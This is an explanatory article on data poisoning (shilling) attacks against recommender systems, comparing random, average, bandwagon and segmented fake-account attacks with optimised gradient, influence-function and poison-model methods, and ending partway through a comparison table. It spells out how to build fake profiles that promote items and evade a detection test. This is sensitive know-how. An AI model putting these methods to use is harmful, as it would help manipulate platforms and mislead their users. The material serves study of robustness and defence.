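# Optimised data poisoning of recommender systems compared with random and average-rating attacks

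## What is a poisoning attack on a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that picks items a user is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, news sites, and film and music services use such systems, many of which learn from their users' ratings, clicks and purchases. Two customers who agreed about ten films will probably agree about an eleventh, so the system can recommend to one what the other liked.

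In a data poisoning attack on a recommender system, an attacker opens accounts and fills them with false ratings or clicks, chosen to change what the system recommends to genuine users. This is possible because recommendations depend on user records, and on most sites anyone can add to those records by opening an account. The attacker needs no access to the site's servers or code. Older papers call this "shilling" or "profile injection". The earliest attacks fill the accounts using a fixed rule, such as rating random items or giving every item its average rating, while newer ones use optimisation to choose each account's ratings or clicks.

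### How ratings become recommendations

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of many users. In the example below, five people have rated seven films from 1 to 5, and a dash marks an unrated film. An attacker will want to promote film T.

| User | A | B | C | D | E | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | 2 |
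| Carla | 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | – | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Eva | 3 | – | 3 | – | – | 4 | – |

To predict what Ana would give T, a *user-based neighbourhood method* finds people whose ratings resemble hers and checks what they gave it. The usual measure of resemblance is the Pearson correlation over the films that both people have rated, which runs from −1 to 1. Ana correlates with Ben at 0.94 and with Carla at 0.76. Dev and Eva have not rated T, so they drop out. The prediction is then

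$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{uv}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{uv}|}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the average of user $u$'s ratings, $w_{uv}$ is the correlation between users $u$ and $v$, and the sums run over the most similar users who have rated item $i$. Ben gave T 1.5 points less than his own average and Carla gave it 1.4 points less than hers. The formula therefore puts Ana about 1.5 points below her average of 3.5, at 2.0.

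An *item-based neighbourhood method* compares columns instead of rows. It finds films whose ratings follow a similar pattern to T's, then predicts Ana's rating of T as a weighted average of her ratings of those films.

*Matrix factorisation* does without neighbours. It gives each user $u$ a short vector $p_u$ and each item $i$ a short vector $q_i$, and predicts a rating as their product, $\hat r_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i$. If Ana's vector were (2.0, 0.5) and T's were (0.7, 1.0), the prediction would be 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9. Training finds the vectors by regularised least squares:

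$$\min_{p,q} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} (r_{u,i} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|q_i\|^2\Big)$$

The first sum measures the error on the ratings that exist. The $\lambda$ term keeps the vectors small so that the model does not just memorise a handful of ratings. The first sum treats false ratings the same way as true ones. If a fake user gives T a 5, training shifts T's vector towards the fake user's vector, which raises T's predicted rating for genuine users whose vectors point in a similar direction.

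Most users never see the predictions, only a *top-N list* of the N items with the highest predicted scores among those the user has not rated yet. An item's position in the list matters a great deal because people stop reading partway down. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) analysed logs of 137,991 searches on MovieLens, their research group's film recommender at the University of Minnesota, and found that the median search ended within the first 40 films.

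Star ratings are *explicit feedback*. Many sites have only *implicit feedback*, meaning clicks, views or purchases that the site records as present or absent. These data contain no dislikes. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that a page that gets less attention than another is probably less liked, but that doesn't mean anyone disliked it.

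### What the attacker controls, and to what end

A *fake user* is an account that the attacker controls, together with all its ratings or clicks. It gives the *target item* the highest possible rating if the attacker wants to promote it and the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it. The other items that the account rates are *filler items*. They determine which genuine users the fake user resembles, and so whose recommendations it can change. If a fake user rated only T, it would share no film with Ana, so a neighbourhood method could not compute a similarity between them and would not use that account's ratings in her recommendations.

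The attacker can add only a limited number of fake users, $m$, each of whom rates a limited number of filler items, $n$. These limits reflect the effort an attack takes and the risk of discovery. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, note that a site can cap how fast an account adds ratings, which makes a few short profiles much more practical than many long ones. They also note that an attack that needs every item's average rating takes more work to prepare than one that needs only a list of best-sellers.

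Promotion and demotion (often called "push" and "nuke" in the literature) target one item or a small set of items. A third goal is to degrade the whole system, so that everyone gets worse recommendations and users leave, perhaps for a competitor. These goals call for different measures, because an attack can succeed in promoting an item while barely affecting the system's overall accuracy. When Lam and Riedl promoted or demoted 22 films, the system's average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 points on a five-point scale, even where the target films appeared in many users' recommendation lists.

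The standard measure of a promotion attack is the *hit ratio*, HR@N, which is the share of genuine users whose list of N recommendations contains the target item. If a site has 1,000 genuine users and the target appears in the ten-item lists of 40 of them, HR@10 is 4%. The denominator varies between papers. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) counts only users who have not yet rated the target. If 200 of the 1,000 had already rated it, the same 40 lists would give 40/800, or 5%.

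Older work often reports the *prediction shift* instead, which is the average change in the target's predicted rating. This can mislead, because an item's predicted rating can rise from 2 to 3 without the item appearing in any user's recommendation list.

*Attack size* is the number of fake users as a percentage of genuine users. Most of the early experiments use the MovieLens 100K dataset, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, so a 1% attack adds nine or ten fake accounts.

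### The random, average and bandwagon attacks

A *simple attack* creates its fake users by a fixed rule, without using a model of the recommender. Three such rules are common in the literature, and all of them give the target the top rating when the goal is to promote it.

- The **random attack** picks filler items at random and draws each rating from the distribution of all ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl used a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, the values for MovieLens as a whole.
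- The **average attack** also picks its fillers at random, but draws each rating from a distribution centred on that item's own mean. A film that people rate at 4.2 on average gets about 4.2.
- The **bandwagon attack** puts a few of the most frequently rated items into every fake user and gives them the maximum rating. It fills the remaining places as the random attack does.

In the example table, the mean of all 22 ratings is 3.1. Films A, C and E have means of 4, 2 and 3, and A is the most popular film because everyone rated it. Below is one fake user of each kind, with three fillers per user. In a real attack, each account would draw its own fillers, but here all three accounts use the same films so that only the ratings differ.

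| Fake user | A | C | E | T | Correlation with Ana | Ana's predicted rating of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | | 2.0 |
| Random | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −0.19 | 2.0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| Bandwagon | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 2.9 |

The random fake user has no effect on Ana's prediction because its correlation with her is below 0.1, the cutoff for neighbours in all the early experiments. The average fake user becomes her closest neighbour, and a second copy would raise the prediction to 3.6. The bandwagon fake user resembles her just as closely but raises the prediction slightly less, because its average rating is higher and so closer to the 5 it gives T.

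The example makes the average attack look somewhat better than it is. Correlations based on only three shared films vary widely, and the same random fake user happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with Carla. Over many draws, though, random ratings have an average correlation of zero with any given person's ratings, while item means correlate positively with most people's ratings because most people like good films better than bad ones.

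This difference disappears under implicit feedback. The recommender records only that an account clicked on A, C, E and T, so the random and average fake users in the table become identical. By definition, the two attacks choose their fillers in the same way and differ only in rating values, which implicit data do not contain. The bandwagon attack remains distinct because it includes different items. Demotion also changes, since an attacker cannot click on an item negatively. He can instead promote other items until they push the target out of people's lists, a method that Chen and colleagues also describe for ratings.

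### What the early experiments found

Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2011), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*, date active research on the problem to 2002. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004) gave it its first extended treatment in *Collaborative Recommendation*. They split robustness into two parts: whether recommendations stay accurate when the data contain noise, possibly deliberate, and whether they stay stable. Their attacks on a user-based method succeeded in both raising and lowering predicted ratings. But according to Mobasher and colleagues, the fake users in that study were copies of whole profiles from the real database with a rating for the target added. An outsider rarely has access to such profiles. A follow-up by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, reported that attacks could succeed even with little knowledge of the system's statistics.

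Lam and Riedl introduced the random and average attacks in the form that later work adopted, except that their fake users rated all 3,404 films in the catalogue instead of a random subset. They did this because practical neighbourhood methods scale a correlation down when two people have rated few of the same films (theirs did so below 50), and short fake profiles would have lost most of their influence. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to 7,463 genuine ones, an attack size of 0.3% to 1.3%, and promoted 22 films at once. They measured the prediction shift and the number of target films in an average user's top 40. Before the attack, that number was 0.57 for the user-based method and 0.24 for the item-based one.

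| Method | Fake users | Shift, random | Shift, average | Change in top 40, random | Change in top 40, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | +711% | +1,286% |
| User-based | 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | +1,649% | +1,918% |
| Item-based | 25 | 0.03 | 0.36 | +150% | +158% |
| Item-based | 100 | 0.07 | 0.47 | +229% | +117% |

On the user-based method, the average attack had the largest effect at every size. Twenty-five fake users from the average attack moved predictions further than 100 from the random attack. With 100 fake users, the average attack put roughly 11 of the 22 target films into a typical top 40. It works better because, as in the small table, ratings near the item means make a fake user resemble more genuine users, so it enters more neighbourhoods.

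The random attack may have worked because some fake users resembled real users by chance. The average MovieLens user in this dataset had rated 134 films. Over 134 shared films, the correlation between a user's ratings and random ones varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so roughly one random fake user in eight would pass the threshold of 0.1 by luck. Out of 100 fake users, about a dozen would qualify for a neighbourhood of 20. If few genuine users have rated the target, few would compete with that dozen for the 20 places.

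This fits another of Lam and Riedl's findings, that obscure films were the easiest to promote with the average attack on the user-based method. A film's popularity before the attack explained most of the variation in how far it rose in people's lists ($r^2$ = 0.87). New products are obscure by definition, and they are the ones sellers most want to push. Lam and Riedl had expected the amount of disagreement about a film to matter, but it made no difference.

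The average attack's lead over the random attack shrinks as the number of fake users grows. In the top-40 measure, its effect is nearly twice as large at 25 fake users but only about one sixth larger at 100. On the item-based method, the random attack raised the target films' presence in the lists more than the average attack did at both 50 and 100 fake users, although it barely moved their predicted ratings. Both effects were small in absolute terms, with fewer than one target film per list after the strongest promotion attack. When 100 random fake users tried to demote the films on the item-based method, the films appeared 333% more often, a result for which Lam and Riedl could offer only a tentative explanation. The average attack's advantage is therefore a finding about user-based neighbourhood methods and does not carry over to recommenders in general.

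The item-based method resisted because of how it calculates predictions. As Burke and colleagues put it, an attacker adds whole rows to the table but can only lengthen a column, so the genuine ratings of T remain alongside the false ones. The prediction for Ana is also a weighted average of her own past ratings, which an attacker cannot change. He can change only the weights, which reflect how similar T appears to be to the films she has rated. To compute the similarity between T and another film, A, the method takes each user who rated both, subtracts that user's average from the two ratings and multiplies the results. A fake user adds much to the similarity only if it rates both films far above its own average. The average attack gives its filler films ratings scattered around the middle, so most of the products are small or cancel out.

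The bandwagon attack was meant to spare the attacker from learning each item's mean rating. It relies instead on knowing which items are best-sellers, which anyone can find out. Mobasher and colleagues found it about as effective as the average attack against user-based methods, but both did poorly against an item-based method.

The same group then designed an attack to exploit how the item-based method calculates similarity. Their *segmented attack* gives the maximum rating to the target, T, and to a few films that a particular audience loves, and the minimum to every other filler. The products for the chosen films become large and positive, which raises T's calculated similarity to them. The test audience was people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five horror films, among them *Alien* and *Psycho*. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks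 In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that an attack of 1%, about ten accounts, raised the target's predicted rating within this audience by about 0.6 points on the item-based method. The average effect over all users was unremarkable, but an attacker promoting a horror film mainly needs to reach horror fans.

Williams and colleagues also found that the average attack could work well when each fake account rated only a small set of filler items, while the random attack usually had an effect only when each account rated nearly the whole catalogue. They also found a method that resisted attacks better than either neighbourhood method, particularly when the attacks were small. It uses a probabilistic model to group users into overlapping clusters and bases its recommendations on the clusters, so no single profile is used directly in a recommendation.

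The early hope that item-based methods might be safe had gone by the time of the group's journal article, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007). The article used simulations of a wider range of attacks and concluded that user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrid systems, which combine several kinds of recommender, may be more robust. The attack that worked against the item-based method used fillers chosen with the method's formula in mind, though people still chose them by hand from a list of well-known horror films.

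## How are optimised fake users computed?

In an optimised attack, the attacker computes the fake users' data rather than choosing it by a fixed rule or human judgement. He trains a *surrogate model*, a copy or imitation of the recommender, and measures how changes to the fake users' data would affect the surrogate's recommendations. He then adjusts the data to get the target item recommended to as many people as possible. Most of the methods below assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows the recommender's design and settings and has all its data.

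### The problem to solve

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, pose the task for star ratings as maximising the target's hit ratio. The version below also writes out the training step, which Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, make explicit. Let $R$ be the genuine ratings and $\tilde R$ the ratings of the $m$ fake users, with 0 for an item that a fake user leaves unrated. The attacker wants

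$$\max_{\tilde R}\ \mathrm{HR@}N(t;\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,R\cup\tilde R)$$

Each fake user rates the target $t$ and at most $n$ fillers, and every rating is a whole number no higher than $r_{\max}$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters the recommender learns, such as the vectors $p_u$ and $q_i$ in matrix factorisation, and $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ is its training loss.

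This is a *bilevel* problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker chooses $\tilde R$, but the hit ratio depends on $\theta^*$, which is learned from data that includes $\tilde R$. To score one candidate set of fake users exactly, the attacker has to add it to the data, train the recommender from scratch and count the lists that contain the target.

The attacker cannot do this for every candidate. In MovieLens 100K, there are about $10^{46}$ ways to choose 20 filler films for a single account from the other 1,681 films, before assigning any ratings. Fang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to find the best answer.

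The usual way to handle a search this large is to follow a gradient, which means repeatedly changing each number slightly in whichever direction improves the result. That fails here because ratings are whole numbers and the hit ratio changes in jumps. Suppose the tenth and last film on Ana's list has a predicted rating of 3.5. Raising her predicted rating for T from 2.0 to 3.4 doesn't change the hit ratio, but raising it by another 0.2 puts T on her list, and she then counts towards the hit ratio. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change the ratings.

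Gradient-based attacks therefore solve a smoother problem and convert the answer back. They share a loop:

1. Start with some fake users, for instance random ones.
2. Train the surrogate on the genuine and fake data together.
3. Compute an *attack loss*, a smooth quantity that falls as the target does better.
4. Compute the derivative of the attack loss with respect to each fake rating.
5. Move each fake rating a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then bring it back to a permitted value.
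6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is the hard one because, in matrix factorisation, a fake rating affects Ana's prediction only by changing the vectors that training produces. The attacker therefore needs the derivative of those vectors with respect to the fake ratings.

### Gradients through a fitted factorisation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found a way to approximate that derivative without following the training run. They use the fact that training ends where the training loss is flat. For an item's vector, this condition (one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions of optimisation theory) is

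$$\lambda q_i=\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}(r_{u,i}-p_u\cdot q_i)\,p_u$$

where the sum includes fake users. If fake user $v$ raises its rating of $i$ a little, $q_i$ has to move for the two sides to stay equal. Treating the users' vectors as constant gives the size of the move:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{v,i}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u\ \text{rated}\ i}p_u p_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1}p_v$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The product of this with Ana's vector is the effect on her predicted rating.

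The same top rating from a fake user can raise or lower a person's prediction for the target, depending on the fake user's vector. Let Ana's vector be (2.0, 0.5) as before, let $\lambda$ be 1, and suppose three accounts have rated T: Ben with vector (2, 1), Carla with (1, 1) and a fake user with (2, 0). Each extra point that the fake user gives T raises Ana's prediction by 0.43. If the fake user's vector were (0, 2), each extra point would lower it by 0.18. The fake user's vector comes from its ratings, most of which are fillers.

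Li and colleagues apply the derivative to two goals. An *availability attack* degrades the whole system by moving every unseen prediction as far as possible from its original value, and an *integrity attack* promotes or demotes chosen items. With $\hat r$ for predictions before the attack and $\hat r'$ for predictions after it, the attacker maximises

$$G_{\text{avail}}=\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}}(\hat r'_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i})^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad G_{\text{integ}}=\sum_u\sum_{i\in J}w_i\,\hat r'_{u,i}$$

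where $J$ is the set of chosen items and $w_i$ is positive for promotion and negative for demotion. He can also maximise a weighted sum of the two. A negative weight on the availability term gives an attack that moves the chosen item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, which makes it less conspicuous. This has a price. In a demotion test on MovieLens, with ratings shifted to run from −2 to 2, the item's average predicted rating fell from 0.8 to about −0.3 when the attack ignored side effects, and only to about −0.1 when it tried to limit them.

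The basic algorithm, *projected gradient ascent* (PGA), follows the loop above and clips any rating that leaves the permitted range. The limit on fillers per account makes the set of permitted profiles hard to search, so PGA draws each account's fillers at random at the start and then changes only the ratings. PGA would have nothing to optimise on a site that records only clicks, because there would be no ratings to change.

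Random fillers are also easy to spot, since real people rate popular films far more often than obscure ones. Li and colleagues therefore built a variant that imitates genuine users. It treats the fake ratings as a random draw from a distribution that favours both ordinary-looking ratings and damage:

$$p(\tilde R\mid R)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{v,i}\frac{(\tilde r_{v,i}-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\beta\,G(\tilde R)\Big)$$

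Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of item $i$'s genuine ratings, and $G$ is the attacker's goal. When $\beta$ is near zero, the fake users' ratings scatter around the item means, much as in the average attack. A larger $\beta$ makes the attack more damaging but the ratings less like ordinary ones. Sampling exactly from this distribution is infeasible, so the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. At the end, it keeps the items whose computed ratings are furthest from zero for each fake user, so in this variant the calculation does choose the filler items.

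The only detection test tried was a paired t-test on which items the accounts rate. It separated PGA's fake accounts from genuine users (p < 0.05) but did not separate the SGLD variant's accounts at $\beta$ = 0.6 (p around 0.7). The high p-value means only that this test found no difference, and the attacker had tuned $\beta$ with the same test. Imitating genuine users made the SGLD variant slightly less effective than PGA, but both did more damage than uniformly random profiles.

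Li and colleagues also derived gradients for nuclear norm minimisation, a related method that completes a rating table by penalising complexity directly instead of fixing the vectors' length. This method needs more computation, so they tested it on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films, and saw similar behaviour.

### Aiming at the top-N list

The integrity goal adds up predicted ratings, which can rise without the target entering anyone's list. Fang and colleagues aim at the lists. They build one fake user at a time. Its ratings $w$ may take any value from 0 to $r_{\max}$ during the calculation, and the method minimises

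$$\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}g(\hat r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,t})+\eta\|w\|_1,\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

where $\Gamma_u$ is user $u$'s top-N list and $S$ is a set of genuine users. The function $g$ is a smoothed step. In their experiments $b$ = 0.01, so $g$ is 0.993 when a listed item leads the target by 0.05 points, 0.5 at a tie and 0.007 when it trails by 0.05. The inner sum is then roughly the number of items on the user's list that outrank the target. The last term, the sum of the ratings' sizes times a small constant $\eta$, pushes most ratings towards zero and stands in for the limit on fillers.

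The choice of $b$ also determines whose lists affect the gradient most. The slope of $g$ is about five thousand times smaller at a lead of 0.1 points than at a tie, so most of the gradient comes from people whose lists the target just misses, while those for whom it is far from the list contribute almost nothing.

Fang and colleagues narrow the audience further by filling $S$ with 400 *influential users*, the people whose ratings most affect predictions for the target. Finding them directly would mean deleting each user in turn and retraining. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. If user $k$ had never rated item $j$, user $o$'s predicted rating of the target would change by about

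$$\Phi_{(k,j)\to(o,t)}\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta\hat r_{o,t}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_{k,j}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings and $\ell_{k,j}$ is the term that this one rating contributes to the training loss. From right to left, $\nabla_\theta\ell_{k,j}$ is the pull that the rating exerts on the model's parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the pull into the distance the parameters would move without it. The gradient of $\hat r_{o,t}$ converts that movement into a change in the prediction.

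A user's influence $\pi(k,t)$ is the sum of the absolute values $|\Phi|$ over all of $k$'s ratings and all users $o$. Because of the absolute values, someone whose ratings hold the target down counts as much as someone whose ratings lift it. The influence of a set is

$$F(S,t)=\sum_{k\in S}\pi(k,t)$$

Fang and colleagues select the set greedily, adding the most influential remaining user each time. They prove that the result reaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the highest possible $F$. This bound is weaker than it needs to be. $F$ is a sum of individual scores, so the greedy method picks the 400 highest scorers, which are the best possible set. The sum also ignores overlap between users, so two users with the same tastes count double even if removing both would change little more than removing one. The guarantee covers only this selection, and no theorem in the paper bounds how close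 the finished attack comes to the best hit ratio.

Selecting influential users seems to add little over using all users. With an attack size of 3% on Yelp reviews, HR@10 was 54.3% with influential users, 53.2% with all users and 49.2% with 400 random users. At 0.5%, using all users did slightly better than using influential users.

Fang and colleagues compute the derivative with Li and colleagues' formula, again holding genuine users' vectors constant. Once $w$ has converged, they choose the $n$ items with the largest values as fillers and give the target the top rating. They then discard the computed filler ratings and draw each filler's final rating from a normal distribution with that item's mean and variance, so that the account looks ordinary. They add the account to the data and repeat the calculation for the next one, without revising earlier accounts.

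The finished fake user therefore rates its filler items as the average attack would, and the optimisation determines only which items it rates.

### Letting a poisoned model choose the fillers

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attack *neural matrix factorisation*, a recommender that combines the product of a user's and an item's vectors with a small neural network. They judged the gradient loop impractical for this model because the network would have to be retrained after each change to a fake user, possibly thousands of times per account. Differentiating a prediction also gives no gradient for the ratings, because the model's inputs are user and item identifiers.

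Their method works backwards from a successful attack. They build a model of the recommender as it might look afterwards, add a fake user to it, and predict which items that user would like. Recommenders learn to give high scores to items that people have rated, so an account that had rated the predicted items is, they argue, the kind that could have produced the poisoned recommender.

The model that plays this part is the *poison model*. It has the same structure as the target recommender, and its loss combines normal training with the attack:

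$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\Big(\|\hat y_v\|_2^2+\eta\sum_{u}\max\big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log\hat y_{u,i}-\log\hat y_{u,t},\,-\kappa\big\}\Big)$$

$\hat y$ is a predicted score between 0 and 1, $L_u$ is user $u$'s recommendation list, and the sum runs over genuine users who have not rated the target. The term inside the braces compares the target's score with that of the last item on the list. If the last item scores 0.8 and the target 0.2, the term is log 4, or about 1.4, and it shrinks as the target's score rises. With $\kappa$ = 1, the term keeps shrinking after the target has entered the list, until the target's score is about 2.7 times that of the last item. This margin should help the attack work even if the poison model differs from the real system.

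For each fake user, the method goes through these steps:

1. Add an account that has rated only the target, and train the model on the normal loss until it recommends well.
2. Continue training with the attack terms included.
3. Read off the model's predicted scores for the new account.
4. Multiply each score by that item's *selection probability*, which starts at 1, and take the $n$ highest as fillers.
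5. Multiply the selection probability of each chosen filler by a factor $\delta$ below 1.
6. Draw the filler ratings from each item's normal distribution, add the account to the data and begin the next.

Without the factor $\delta$, the model would tend to select the same filler items for every fake account. With $\delta$ = 0.9, an item scoring 0.90 drops to 0.81 after one use, so an unused item scoring 0.85 then ranks above it. Huang and colleagues reason that varied fillers connect the target with more items and therefore more people. In tests on MovieLens 100K, the attack worked better with $\delta$ below 1 than with $\delta$ = 1, and best at around 0.9. They recommend a smaller factor for sparser data. On music data from Last.fm they used 0.3, and no filler appeared in more than two fake accounts.

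The weight $\lambda$ has to keep the poison model similar to one a site would use. A site checks a newly trained recommender against held-out data, so it would not use a model that promotes the target but recommends badly. The authors initially set $\lambda$ so that the attack loss and the loss on held-out data have about the same order of magnitude.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this method is heuristic. There is no proof that training on the chosen accounts would produce the state that the poison model imitates. The method avoids the nested derivative but requires training a model for every fake user. On the larger MovieLens 1M dataset, where a 5% attack means about 300 accounts, they generated five accounts at a time to save computation.

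### Differentiating through the training steps

Tang and colleagues went back to the bilevel problem to see how much the shortcuts in the gradient had cost. They work with implicit feedback, so the fake data $\tilde X$ consist of ones and zeros. Their attack loss is small when the target's score exceeds the scores of other items for as many users as possible:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_u\log\frac{\exp(\hat r_{u,t})}{\sum_i\exp(\hat r_{u,i})}$$

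By the chain rule, its derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\tilde X}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\tilde X}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\tilde X}$$

The direct part can be nonzero only if the model uses the click data when it makes a prediction. Matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent predicts from the learned vectors alone, so its direct part is zero. The attacker needs only the indirect part, which comes from the data's effect on training.

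Tang and colleagues exaggerate when they say that all earlier attacks ignored the indirect part completely. Li and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both account for how training moves the item vectors. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as direct. With the users' vectors fixed, an item's vector is an explicit formula in the ratings, so Tang and colleagues count its derivative as direct.

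However, the earlier gradients leave out the way filler ratings affect the target. In the small example with Ana, the fake user's vector determined whether its rating of T helped or hurt. Filler ratings change that vector, but in the published formulas a filler rating changes only the filler's own item vector. When the only goal is to promote the target, Li and colleagues' formula therefore gives a derivative of zero for every filler. Under Fang and colleagues' loss, apart from the penalty on rating size, a filler matters only where it is on people's lists and competes with the target. Both attacks still promoted their targets in tests, perhaps largely because every fake account gave the target a high rating.

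To recover the missing part, Tang and colleagues treat training as a long formula. Each step of gradient descent computes new parameters from the previous ones and the data, $\theta^{(l)}=\theta^{(l-1)}-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can start from the attack loss and work backwards through all $L$ steps, adding up the effect of the fake data at each:

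$$-\alpha\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_l^{\top}B_l,\qquad a_l=(I-\alpha H_l)\,a_{l+1}$$

Here $a_l$ is the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the parameters after step $l$, and $H_l$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at that point. $B_l$ measures how the fake data change the training gradient used in step $l$.

This is called *unrolling*. Standard machine-learning libraries do the differentiation automatically. After each update, a threshold turns the fake data back into ones and zeros.

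The attacker has to keep a copy of the model from every training step, and time and memory grow in proportion to the number of steps. For a factorisation with vectors of length 128 on about 13,000 users and 14,000 items, one copy takes roughly 14 megabytes and a thousand copies take 14 gigabytes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues later reran the attack to test a defence in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024). The attack worked on two datasets but ran out of memory on a third, the news dataset MIND, where the attack of Huang and colleagues still ran.

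Unrolling only the last few training steps takes less computation but omits part of the derivative. How much it omits depends on how training proceeds. Suppose a model has a single parameter that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fake rating at each step. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the last step accounts for half of the full derivative and the last two for three quarters. With $\alpha$ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the last five account for only 8% of it. In a model with many parameters, the truncated derivative can also point in a different direction from the full one.

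Tang and colleagues measured how much the attack weakens when fewer training steps are unrolled. They used artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, and a surrogate identical to the recommender under attack. Unrolling all 100 training steps brought the target's HR@10 to 56.8%, and unrolling only the last 5% of them brought it to 36.8%. The attack hardly changed how well the system recommended other items. The number of fake users was 11% of the number of genuine users, which is far more than in most experiments. Tang and colleagues also warn that the ratio between the two results will vary with the data and the model.

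Tang and colleagues tried a second surrogate, an *item-based autoencoder*. This neural network compresses an item's column of clicks and then reconstructs it. Because the clicks are its input, the direct part of the derivative is not zero. On the artificial data, unrolling many steps did much better than using the direct part alone, but unrolling every step was not the best setting. They suspect that a slightly wrong gradient helps the search escape poor local solutions.

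The test on real data used Gowalla, a record of the places people checked in to, with 13,100 users, 14,000 venues and 131 fake users. The attacker computed the fake users on one surrogate and then trained six different recommenders on the poisoned data. Fake users from the factorisation with 10% of its steps unrolled raised the targets on all six. Those from a factorisation that used only the earlier kind of gradient did much worse in most cases. The two surrogates also used different training algorithms, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference, although they recommended about equally well. Random clicks worked only some of the time. With the autoencoder as surrogate, unrolling brought no improvement in most cases. The evidence that unrolling helps is therefore good for factorisation but weak for the autoencoder.

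The table shows HR@50, in per cent, for the unrolled factorisation attack. Each target is a set of five venues, and a list counts as a hit if it contains any of them, so the figures are higher than they would be for a single item. Popular venues are the top 5% by clicks, and unpopular venues are the bottom half.

| Recommender | Popular, before | Popular, after | Unpopular, before | Unpopular, after |
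|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.14 | 14.05 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| Item-based autoencoder | 10.43 | 12.68 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.77 | 12.54 | 0.18 | 1.75 |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.57 | 16.82 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Metric learning | 11.59 | 15.95 | 0.19 | 1.74 |
| Item-based neighbourhood | 14.98 | 25.54 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, possibly because the items' vectors lie further from those of genuine users. Lam and Riedl had found the opposite for the average attack on a user-based method. Tang and colleagues' results support their conclusion on every recommender except neural collaborative filtering when gains are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, however, unpopular venues gained far more. On matrix factorisation, their hit ratio rose about 37-fold, while the hit ratio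 of popular venues rose by less than half.

The optimised fake users clicked on popular and obscure venues in nearly the same proportions as genuine users, unlike the random ones. However, they formed a suspicious cluster in the variational autoencoder's internal representation of users, though not in the representation learned by the factorisation model used to compute them.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) still alternates between training the surrogate and updating the fake data, but adds a third optimisation between these steps. The added step searches for a worst-case version of the surrogate and computes the gradient there, so that the fake users depend less on the surrogate being an accurate copy.

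### The methods side by side

| Method | What it optimises | Main approximations | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, PGA | Ratings of randomly chosen fillers and chosen items, for overall error or the chosen items' predicted ratings | Constant user vectors in the gradient | Matrix factorisation with known data and settings |
| Li and colleagues, SGLD | Ratings and fillers, for the same goals plus resemblance to genuine users | As for PGA, with noisy sampling and a final cut to the permitted number of items | As for PGA |
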